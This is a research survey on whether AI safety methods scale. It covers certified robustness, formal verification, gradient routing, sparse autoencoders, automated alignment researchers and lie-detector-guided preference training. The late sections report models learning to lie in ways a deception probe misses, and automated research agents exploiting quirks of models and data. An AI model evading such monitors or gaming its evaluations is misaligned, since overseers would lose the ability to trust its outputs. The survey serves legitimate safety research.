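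This criticism applies most to stability guarantees, since wrong answers can be stable too. It applies less to erase-and-check, whose guarantee is specifically about harmful requests. A refusal still can't show whether the user was an attacker, but that doesn't matter here because the harmful request goes unanswered either way.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's actions will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The water-tank shield is a small example, in which the tank's inflow and outflow rates are the world model and "never overflow or run dry" is the specification.

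Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification will not work for the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. That model can be simple for a bridge or a water tank, but proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists, and detailed measurements to put into it. Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine may no longer hold once the machine is in use, since its owner could alter it and only continual inspection would show this. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

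Defenders of the proposal accept that every guarantee depends on a model of the world, but they reply that the model need not describe everything. It can allow for more than could actually happen, as the shield did by assuming the worst inflow, or it can give probabilities, in which case the proof shows only that the risk is below a chosen limit. The AI system itself may not need a proof if a simpler, verified gatekeeper checks everything it does. AI systems could also help write the models and proofs, leaving people to check them.

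Events since 2024 support the defenders on how much work proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Gross and Agrawal, who had worked on the compact proofs, were among its authors. A proof-writing system that works on this scale could in principle also verify gatekeepers, if they are ordinary programs.

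But those proofs concern software, and code defines exactly what software does. They do not show how a language model will behave or how its output will affect people. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write from experience at a verification company that a checked proof covers only its own model of the system and its own specification. They find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions, which were the subject of Dickson's main objection.

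The guarantees for language models are limited by how they specify harm. Erase-and-check has a complete proof, but it counts as harmful only what its filter recognises as harmful. The probability bounds rely on an oracle to decide what is harmful, and that oracle may be an unverified neural network. A better verifier would not improve either guarantee. In the DNA example, a gatekeeper could provably reject every order for a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. That would be useful protection, but no proof would show that the list was complete.

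The disagreement is therefore partly about which tasks matter. The defenders have the better case where people can state the harm and model the surroundings, as with memory errors in a program or a valve on a tank, and AI-written proofs have strengthened that case. Dickson's objection still holds for open-ended conversation and biology, because nobody has specified harm precisely enough to prove that a system avoids it.

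## How long scaling took and which early signs predicted it

Randomized smoothing worked on ImageNet in its first papers. Training on computed bounds, which began a year earlier, still has no useful result on full-size images. The table shows how long each method family took to scale, counted from its first demonstration. A dash means image size is irrelevant to the method.

| Method | First demonstration | Years to ImageNet-size inputs | Years to a billion parameters | Outcome | Main price |
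|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2018, MNIST to ImageNet | 0 | 857 million after 4 | Scaled | Thousands of runs per certificate |
| Networks with a sensitivity limit | 2017, small pictures | 6 | 6 or 9 | Scaled | Special architecture, lower accuracy |
| Private training | 2016, 1,000 hidden units | 6 | 9 | Scaled | More data, weaker models |
| Cost limits for agents | 2017, 9,000 parameters | – | 6 | Scaled | Relies on a learned measure of harm |
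| Adversarial training | 2017, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1 | 7 | Partly scaled | About nine times the computation, no proof |
| Exact verification | 2017, 13,000 parameters | 5 | Not reached | Partly scaled | Many questions time out |
| Shields for agents | 2017, hundreds of states | – | At most 9 | Partly scaled | No proof about later steps |
| Training on computed bounds | 2017, 165,000 parameters | Not reached | Not reached | Stalled | Large loss of clean accuracy |
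| Side-effect penalties | 2018, dozens of states | – | Not reached | Stalled, provisionally | Less reward on some tasks |

### What the waiting times measure

The methods with a known date for their first use on a billion-parameter model all reached that size between 2023 and 2026, regardless of when they were introduced. The time they took therefore probably depended a good deal on when models of that size became common. Erase-and-check, a 2023 defence that runs a safety filter on shortened copies of a prompt, used a filter with billions of parameters in its first paper. The time a method took to reach ImageNet is a better measure of the method itself, because the dataset was already a standard test before any of these methods appeared.

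Some of the starting dates are debatable. Exact verification began before 2017, on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, so it took longer to scale than the table shows. The first sensitivity-limited networks, from 2017, used a penalty that put no firm limit on sensitivity, and counting from the first real certificates would give a shorter scaling time. Adversarial training with single-step attacks reached ImageNet in 2016, a year before the multi-step version that the table counts.

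The sensitivity-limited networks also have two possible dates for reaching a billion parameters, 2023 and 2026. Hu and colleagues list an SLL network from 2023 with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 23.2%, while a rival design with 39 million parameters reached 24.7%. In 2026 a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 32.0% on the same test. The later date is more meaningful because the SLL network's size brought no visible benefit.

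Parameter counts can mislead in exact verification too. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed output bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights. The network had a single hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use, not whether the bounds proved anything useful. Most networks in the verification competition are much smaller. Ladner and colleagues give network sizes for 25 of the 2026 benchmarks, and 20 of them include no network with more than 10 million parameters. Of the other five, only the VGG-16 benchmark lets more than about 300 inputs vary.

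### Scoring the signs

Readers of the early papers could have used seven signs to predict whether a method would scale. The table below shows how well each sign would have predicted the outcome for eight of the nine families. A sign is right if it was favourable for a method that later scaled, or unfavourable for one that did not.

Of the three partly scaled methods, adversarial training counts here as a success because it reached a billion parameters and fell short only on the perturbation radius. Exact verification counts as a failure because the most it has verified at ImageNet size is 18 properties of one network. This comparison excludes shields because the size of the agent's network was never an obstacle for them.

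"Early" means the first paper and roughly the two years after it. For the sensitivity-limited networks, it means everything up to 2022, when their prospects looked worst.

| Favourable sign | Right | Wrong | No clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation grows no faster than the network | Smoothing, sensitivity limits, adversarial training, private training, cost limits, exact verification | – | Computed bounds, side effects |
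| Any architecture will do | Smoothing, adversarial training, private training, cost limits, exact verification, computed bounds | Sensitivity limits, side effects | – |
| Small gap between proofs and attacks | – | Sensitivity limits, exact verification, computed bounds | Smoothing |
| Little accuracy lost, or less with width | Adversarial training, private training, computed bounds | Sensitivity limits, cost limits, exact verification | Smoothing, side effects |
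| Good results at several sizes | Smoothing, adversarial training, private training, exact verification | Sensitivity limits, cost limits | Computed bounds, side effects |
| No proved barrier | Adversarial training, cost limits, exact verification, computed bounds | Private training, side effects | Smoothing, sensitivity limits |
| Suits fast hardware | Smoothing, adversarial training, cost limits, exact verification | Private training, sensitivity limits | Computed bounds, side effects |

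The third sign applies only to the four methods that prove robustness. Five of the eight methods count as successes, so always predicting success would be right five times. Only the first two signs are right more often.

### Computation and architecture

Li and colleagues list how the worst-case computation of each certification method grows with network size. For a network with l layers of w units, running the network once takes about lw² steps, as do interval bounds and sensitivity limits. Tighter linear bounds take lw³, smoothing takes S × lw² for S noisy runs, and exact verification can take 2^(lw).

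For a network with 10 layers of 100 units, interval bounds take lw², or 100,000, steps and tighter linear bounds take lw³, or 10 million. Smoothing with 100,000 runs takes 10 billion steps, and an exact search could take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Doubling the width multiplies the steps for interval bounds and smoothing by four and those for tighter linear bounds by eight, and it raises the exact search's maximum to 2²⁰⁰⁰. Smoothing needs a lot of computation even on small networks, but that computation grows no faster than the computation needed to run the network.

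Needing little computation was not enough for a method to scale. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, only smoothing had reached ImageNet, although interval bounds and sensitivity limits took far less computation. Such a method can run on a large network and still certify almost nothing there.

In the two unclear cases, the prediction depends on which early paper one picks. Wong and Kolter needed a pass through the network for every input value, and called this the "poorest-scaling aspect" of their approach. A year later, interval training needed only about two passes. Scaling then stalled, as a reader of the first paper would have predicted, though a reader of the second would have expected success. Similarly, the first reachability penalty for side effects compared every pair of states, while its successor tracked a few goals.

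The second sign is whether a method works with any architecture. Lecuyer and colleagues argued this in 2018, criticising other certified defences for depending on details such as the type of activation function. Their own method could use Google's Inception network unmodified. A method that works with any architecture can also benefit from other people's work, as smoothing did with diffusion models.

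Whether a method worked with any architecture did not predict scaling in two cases. Sensitivity-limited networks needed a suitable architecture, and researchers eventually designed one to fit the guarantee. Side-effect penalties work with any network, but they have to estimate what an agent could still achieve in its surroundings, and a larger network does not solve that problem.

The two signs are more informative together. Both were favourable for smoothing, adversarial training, private training and cost limits, all of which later worked on large models. Both were unfavourable for exact verification and for Wong and Kolter's training method. The signs did not predict the outcome for methods that needed little computation but restricted the architecture, since interval training stalled and sensitivity-limited networks scaled.

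The newer methods for language models fit this pattern. Erase-and-check treats the chatbot as a black box and works with large models, while bounds on attention need special rules for each operation and have been used only on small models. This is only weak support, because erase-and-check resembles smoothing and the attention bounds extend bound propagation.

### Proofs, attacks and accuracy

A small gap between the maximum error rate a method proves and the error rate attacks cause looks like a sign of quality. Wong and Kolter's method had such gaps in 2017, and the table shows the error rates of networks trained with it. HAR is a set of motion-sensor readings labelled by activity, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

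| Dataset | Radius | Error under attack | Proved upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On three of the four datasets, the proof's result was within three percentage points of the attack's, yet the method stalled. Training had adapted the networks to the bounds. The same bounds proved nothing for ordinary networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. A small gap after such training shows that the network fits the proof method, but not how much performance it lost to do so.

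Exact verification has no gap when it finishes, but that doesn't show how often it will finish on a larger network. General Lipschitz bounds, which limit a network's sensitivity, had the opposite problem. Li and colleagues rank them as the loosest of the deterministic methods, behind even plain intervals. They add in a footnote that these bounds can be tight for networks specially trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, and this exception turned out to matter more than the ranking.

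The loss of accuracy on unaltered images better predicted how computed bounds would fare on larger models. Wong and Kolter's training lowered this accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by about twelve on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, the error on unaltered images rose from 16.01% to 20.38%, even though the perturbation radius was a tenth of the one used for MNIST.

The amount of performance a method lost in early tests failed to predict scaling in two cases. Exact verification loses no accuracy because it doesn't change the network, yet it has not scaled to large models. Cost limits did scale, despite a large early loss. In OpenAI's 2019 tests, agents that met the limit lost most of their reward, but four years later the same Lagrange multiplier method worked on a language model with seven billion parameters.

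How a method's performance loss changes with network width may be a better early sign than how large the loss is. In the first private-training experiments, extra hidden units did not lower accuracy, even though they increased the noise, and in early work on adversarial training, larger networks resisted attacks better. Both methods later worked at a billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma*, private models of that size are still less useful than non-private ones, but a better understanding of how private training scales can narrow the gap.

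Using good results at several sizes to predict scaling is partly circular, because those results already show some scaling. Smoothing had reached ImageNet in its first paper, so there was nothing left to predict about its scaling. This sign also would not have predicted that cost limits would scale, since they were first tested only on tiny networks.

### Proved barriers

Theorems about limits were reliable under their exact conditions but misleading when applied more broadly. The NP-completeness of exact verification correctly suggested that it would scale poorly. Li and colleagues cite a further result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to certify, for every network, even a fixed fraction of the radius an exact verifier can certify. Fast certificates for large networks are still possible, because the result only rules out a guarantee for all networks, and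 designers can choose a network for which a simple bound works well.

Similarly, the convex relaxation barrier applies only to networks whose weights are already fixed, so it does not rule out progress through training. Bound-based training stalled because it reduced accuracy, so the barrier correctly predicted the outcome but did not explain it.

The most damaging mistake was treating theory about convex problems as conclusive for private training, because this led some researchers to design small networks on purpose. The limits on smoothing correctly predicted weak ℓ∞ guarantees at high resolution. But smoothing succeeded with the ℓ2 norm, so those limits were not a reason to dismiss the whole method.

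### Hardware

It is hard to tell early on whether a method will suit fast hardware, because engineers can later change how it runs. Differentially private training needed too much memory until researchers found a way to avoid storing a separate gradient for each example. Reluplex, an early tool for verifying neural networks, used a step-by-step algebraic procedure, while its successors use large matrix multiplications that suit graphics processors.

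Memory is now one of the limits on verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors in two ways, one of which gave each processor half of every table of numbers. This reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on the billion-weight network, but for deeper networks it had to fall back on interval bounds inside the split layers. On one six-layer network, these bounds were off by more than 700, far too loose to prove anything.

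The second way stored the weights in pieces and assembled each layer only when needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. When the verifier also had to split units into cases, the adjustable slopes it keeps for each unit took up most of the memory, and storing the weights in pieces did not reduce that. Borrowing techniques from large-scale training may therefore help less than the first result suggests.

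### The view from 2022

The sensitivity-limited networks are the hardest case for any set of early signs. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that bounds of this kind "tend to be very loose on expressive networks". The best CIFAR-10 results three years later were largely consistent with this. With thirteen times as many parameters, the CPL network was only a tenth of a point ahead of the LOT network at a radius of 36/255. Nobody had reported a result on full-size ImageNet, the layers used too much memory for large images, and standard attention had no finite Lipschitz constant.

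The first ImageNet certificates came in January 2023. Months earlier, five of the seven signs in the table above were unfavourable, and a careful reader would have wrongly concluded that the method had stalled.

A more encouraging sign, already clear in 2018, was that a certificate took only one ordinary run of the network, whatever its size. The obstacle to scaling therefore had to be in the layers or the training. But interval training had the same advantage and still failed to scale, so this was only weak evidence that the method would succeed.

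A 2019 theorem also gave reason for hope, because it suggested that the poor accuracy came from particular network designs and not from the sensitivity limit itself. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with limited weights can approximate any function that obeys the same sensitivity limit if they use GroupSort, an operation that sorts values within small groups. ReLU networks of the same kind cannot even represent the absolute value of a number without weakening the training signal.

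The theorem was still far from a prediction that the method would scale. Brau and colleagues point out that it covers networks with a single output, while a classifier has one per class, and that it uses the ℓ∞ norm, while the certificates use ℓ2. It also doesn't specify how large the network must be or whether training would find the right weights. A similar theorem for residual networks with ReLUs appeared only in 2025, after those networks had already been scaled to ImageNet.

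A third clue was how much certified accuracy varied between designs. At a radius of 108/255, the AOL network of 2022 had a certified accuracy of 49.0% with 136 million parameters. The larger CPL network from the same year had 33.0%, although it was about seven points more accurate on unaltered pictures. When designs of similar size differ by 16 points, size is probably not what limits them, and a better design may help a great deal. By contrast, later reruns of three bound-based training methods at 8/255 put them within 0.13 points of each other. This clue fits both outcomes, but it comes from looking back at two cases, so it needs to be tested on methods whose outcomes are not yet known.

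### What researchers expected

The word "scalable" in a paper's title or abstract did not predict how soon a method would work on large networks. Katz and colleagues used it for Reluplex because their networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could verify. They were also hopeful because programs that solve logic puzzles are often fast in practice, despite being very slow in the worst case. Their hope came true for the aircraft networks, where the hardest proofs went from days to under two minutes, but much less so for larger networks. A 2018 paper on training with sensitivity limits also had "scalable certification" in its title, five years before the approach reached ImageNet.

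Lecuyer and colleagues had better grounds for the claim, since they had already run their method on ImageNet.

Wong and Kolter acknowledged the limits of their own method but wrongly predicted that it would scale further than exact solvers. They thought it had "some chance of success even in large networks" because its computation did not explode combinatorially, and they expected exact solvers never to work at that size. Exact solvers have since proved properties of VGG-16, while Wong and Kolter's training method never reached full-size ImageNet images. The two approaches were later combined, and much of modern verifiers' speed comes from linear bounds of the kind that Wong and Kolter helped develop.

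Cohen and colleagues accurately reported in 2019 that no competing exact method had gone beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and that those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn. They also suspected that smoothing with some other kind of noise might give good guarantees for other norms, but within a year three groups had proved that no noise could do this well for ℓ∞.

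In these papers, the specific statements about what went wrong have held up better than the forecasts. Wong and Kolter identified the quantity that made their method computationally demanding and warned that real attackers could use rotations or printed glasses instead of small pixel changes, and both points still hold.

### Small demonstrations or large models

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether to work on toy examples or on the largest models available. Those who prefer large models say it is best to practise on something as close as possible to the real problem. They argue that this work builds practical skills and tools, and that some solutions may depend on how large models in particular behave. They accept that such experiments are slower and more expensive, but expect the results to be more likely to hold for future systems.

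Others reply that the two kinds of work complement each other. In a large experiment, many things change at once, so a good result is weak evidence for the idea behind it. They think machine learning researchers have often credited an idea with gains that came from something else. They prefer to show an effect first in a simple setting, where they can isolate it, and then on real data. A more optimistic group thinks most practical alignment techniques have scaled well so far, and that larger models may be easier to align.

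Small tests of older safety methods missed some problems and sometimes ranked the methods misleadingly. Label leaking in adversarial training was obvious on ImageNet but had been too rare on MNIST for anyone to notice. Constrained policy optimization beat the simpler Lagrange multiplier method on small robot tasks in 2017 but lost to it on a harder set in 2019.

Small experiments were much better at finding causes. Hu and colleagues' comparison of three architectures on CIFAR-10 helped to explain why deep sensitivity-limited networks performed poorly, and the architecture that did best was the one scaled to ImageNet. An experiment on ImageNet alone would have taken far more compute, and a poor result could have come from the 1,000 classes, the larger images or the loss function. It may be best to use toy demonstrations to explain how a method behaves, and to test at a middle size before relying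 on how they rank methods.

Moving to large models does not help if a problem is still unsolved on small ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that a decade of work has brought slow progress even on toy problems such as resisting small changes to images, partly because researchers often tested their defences poorly. A 2026 version, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describes the corresponding problems for language models as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may fail too.

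Their complaint about evaluation is a good reason to keep some work small-scale, because on CIFAR-10 researchers can at least agree on what counts as a successful attack. Their pessimism about progress fits some methods better than others. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by about 28 points in seven years, and certified ImageNet classifiers went from nonexistent to useful at small perturbation radii.

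### How far to trust the comparison

Eight methods are too few to establish a rule. A sign no better than a coin toss would still be right for at least six of the eight about 14% of the time, and with seven such signs, the chance that at least one would do so is about two in three. The architecture sign was right for exactly six methods, and the computation sign was also right for six, with two unclear, so either result could be luck. The better reason to take both signs seriously is that there is a plausible explanation for why they should work.

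The methods are not independent either. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing also imposes a sensitivity limit, but through noise instead of the weights. They also describe private training that uses a sensitivity limit to bound each example's gradient. Kolter helped develop both bound-based training and the standard form of smoothing. The methods also shared datasets and hardware, so one advance could improve several at once.

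Hindsight also affects the scoring, because the outcomes were known before the signs were chosen and many readings could have gone differently. For instance, counting exact verification as a success would turn its five correct readings into errors and its two errors into correct readings. The computation and architecture signs would then each have five right, while predicting success every time would be right for six of the eight.

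Verification has also received more effort. Large groups have worked on it for a decade, while side-effect penalties had about two years of concentrated attention. If researchers had spent as long on the penalties, they might have found a version that works in larger environments, or a clear reason why none can.

The most serious gap is that the table covers only families of methods that were successful enough for people to keep publishing on them. An idea that worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 and never appeared in print would be a failure, but nobody can count it. Five successes out of eight is therefore probably well above the success rate for all safety methods tried on small networks.

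## Alignment methods now being tried at larger sizes

The signs in the previous section come from methods whose outcomes are already known. Several newer methods deal with what language models know and how they behave. Each has a small-scale demonstration and at least one larger test, but nobody knows yet how well they will work on still larger models. The historical comparison can be used to forecast how five of them will fare.

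### Gradient routing

Ordinary training spreads what a network learns across its weights, which makes it hard to delete one subject afterwards. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, transformers can hold the same information in many components. Where a model stores knowledge can also change with its size. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama models with one and three billion parameters, switching off one or two attention heads caused most of the drop in performance on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An eight-billion-parameter Llama had no such heads.

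Gradient routing avoids this search by choosing the place before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by masks that depend on the training example. For a unit v that feeds into units u, the masked gradient of the loss L is

∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

The mask value α is 1 for the parts of the network that the example is allowed to change and 0 for the rest. The network still computes its answers in the usual way.

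For example, suppose a model computes y = ax + bx and is trained to output 1 when x is 1. If both weights start at 0, ordinary training takes both to 0.5, and deleting b afterwards leaves an output of 0.5. If a mask blocks the updates to a, training takes b to 1, and deleting b leaves an output of 0.

In the first test, a network compressed each MNIST digit into 32 numbers, and masks sent the digits 0–4 to one half of them and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every 0–4. Cloud and colleagues call this decoder a "certificate", though it only shows what one decoder could recover.

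In a language model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of units. Deleting the group at first raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. A little repair training on general text fixed most of the damage to general text. After further training on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above it on general text.

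Routing requires developers to label dangerous text, and so does filtering, which leaves that text out of training. Filtering fails when some of the text has no label, but routing has an advantage here that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In the example above, once labelled examples have brought b to 1, the model already gives the right answer on an unlabelled example. The error is zero, so a does not change even without a mask.

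In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method for confining chosen knowledge to a small part of a model. They first tried it on Spanish in a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The rest of the network learned as much from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leak of about 0.7%. The leak shrank steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The method also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of training text to restore the biology, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

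*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Its version, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The paper measures performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM performed nearly as well as separate models trained on filtered data, with one training run instead of five. When half the labels were missing, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better.

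Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison between GRAM and filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest. GRAM did about as well as filtering at every size, and removal became more thorough as models grew. A simpler method, which trains small add-on weights on top of a filtered model, also did about as well at every size. It did worse than GRAM only when several subjects were switched on together or labels were missing.

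Resistance to attack grew with model size partly because the attacker always got about half a million tokens. If the virology text grew in proportion to the model, the attacker's data equaled a fifth of that text at 50 million parameters and one five-hundredth at 5 billion. A real attacker might use more data against a larger model.

Filtering also works better on larger models, at least when it removes single tokens from the training text, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The case for choosing gradient routing over filtering therefore depends on how it handles missing labels and on its ability to produce several versions of a model from one training run. GRAM's four modules allow 16 versions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

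Other groups have applied the idea to different model designs. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar way to isolate knowledge by source, with no measurable loss on four general benchmarks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its work among separate blocks called experts, and moves hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed.

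### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for knowledge in a network that someone has trained in the ordinary way. Single units are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder takes the list of unit values x, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Vf + b

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises errors in the copy x̂, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input.

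Suppose a network stores three topics in two units, as the points (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is nonzero for all three topics, and its value alone can't distinguish the second from the third. Three features can separate the topics exactly if each takes the dot product of the units' values with one of these points and then applies a ReLU. For the input (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero.

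In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used an autoencoder to split the 512 units of a single-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A year later they trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. When they artificially raised the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

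The larger autoencoders were less efficient. About 65% of the features in the biggest one never became active on a large sample of text. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's internal activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

People wanted the features to help with practical tasks, but the results there were weaker. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the unit values, handled new kinds of request better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. This was one group's work on a task with plenty of labelled examples, which suits probes. Features may be more useful when nobody knows in advance what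 to look for.

Sparse autoencoders have scaled in the sense used here, since they still produce readable features on production models, but this is little evidence that they are useful for safety. Judging an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs a network's activations is like judging a bound by how tightly it fits a network trained for it, a measure that misled readers of the early work on certified training.

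### Methods found by automated researchers

AI agents have also invented methods by trying many ideas on small models. Applying these methods to larger models directly tests whether results from small models carry over.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher represents people supervising a system more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's best possible performance that the student closes. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student gets 75%, but could have reached 80% with perfect teaching, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

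Two human researchers spent a week tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000. The student had four billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47), but the second-best method made coding performance worse.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company cautions that it tested only one idea and used a simple measure. It also noticed that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

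In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built more checks into the search. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in models with two to seven billion parameters. Each failure had several benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another scored zero.

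The variety of benchmarks mattered. When an agent team optimised a method on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another.

When each failure had several benchmarks, the top method outperformed the untrained model on a hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to modestly larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size (4.5 times for deception).

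Twelve agents then repeated the search directly on still larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, working for a week on all ten failures together. An automated audit called Petri scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. This shows that the search works on large models, but not that results from smaller models transfer to them.

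Work on the larger model also took more computation. The ten small searches tried 1,601 methods at about half an hour each on one graphics processor, or about 800 processor-hours of training. The week on the 72-billion-parameter model had 96 processors available, or about 16,000 processor-hours. The increase is roughly proportional to the increase in model size.

In the test closest to production conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours the checkpoint scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the checkpoint's score is weaker evidence of safe behaviour elsewhere than the released model's.

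As a side effect of the improvements, instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check on general ability because its samples were too small to rule out chance.

### Training with a lie detector

When people or cheap models rate a language model's answers, they sometimes prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer, and training then rewards lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave proposed using a linear probe on the model's internal activations to flag answers that look deceptive. Flagged answers go to a careful, expensive rater, and the rest go to a cheap one. The risk is that the model learns to lie in ways the probe misses.

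Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, simulated the raters with a simple rule. An unflagged lie earns 2 points, a true answer 1 and a flagged lie −1, and the chance that the lie wins is

e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

An unflagged lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged one 12% of the time. If the detector catches 60% of lies, the average lie wins only 36% of its comparisons. The danger is that a model can still benefit from lying if it learns to recognise which lies the detector misses.

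Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the method on Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama and 14% from the largest. Larger models in both families did better when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The trend was noisier with weaker detectors.

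Even 14% is high for such a detector. If it still caught 99% of lies after the model was trained, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of answers, even if the model always lied. So it must miss at least 14% of the trained model's lies. Either training favoured lies that the probe does not detect, or the probe works less well on the model's own wording than on the prepared answers used to train it. The problem is smaller in larger models but still present.

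The cost depends mostly on false alarms. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 1.9% from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen, so the expensive rater would have to review about half of Qwen's honest answers. A variant that rejects every flagged answer needs no expensive rater and did about as well, but only when false alarms were rare.

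Other work suggests that the favourable trend depends on the kind of lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters that were told to lie, and found that more capable models were easier to catch. Detectors that use internal values or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on these models, but only 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.65 on 13 models that had been trained to lie. Those 13 models came from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so the effect of size on trained liars is unknown.

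*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in language models trained as lie detectors. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the trained models did barely better than models that had only been prompted to spot lies. Larger models generally did better, though not every increase in size helped.

### Midtraining on documents about aligned AI

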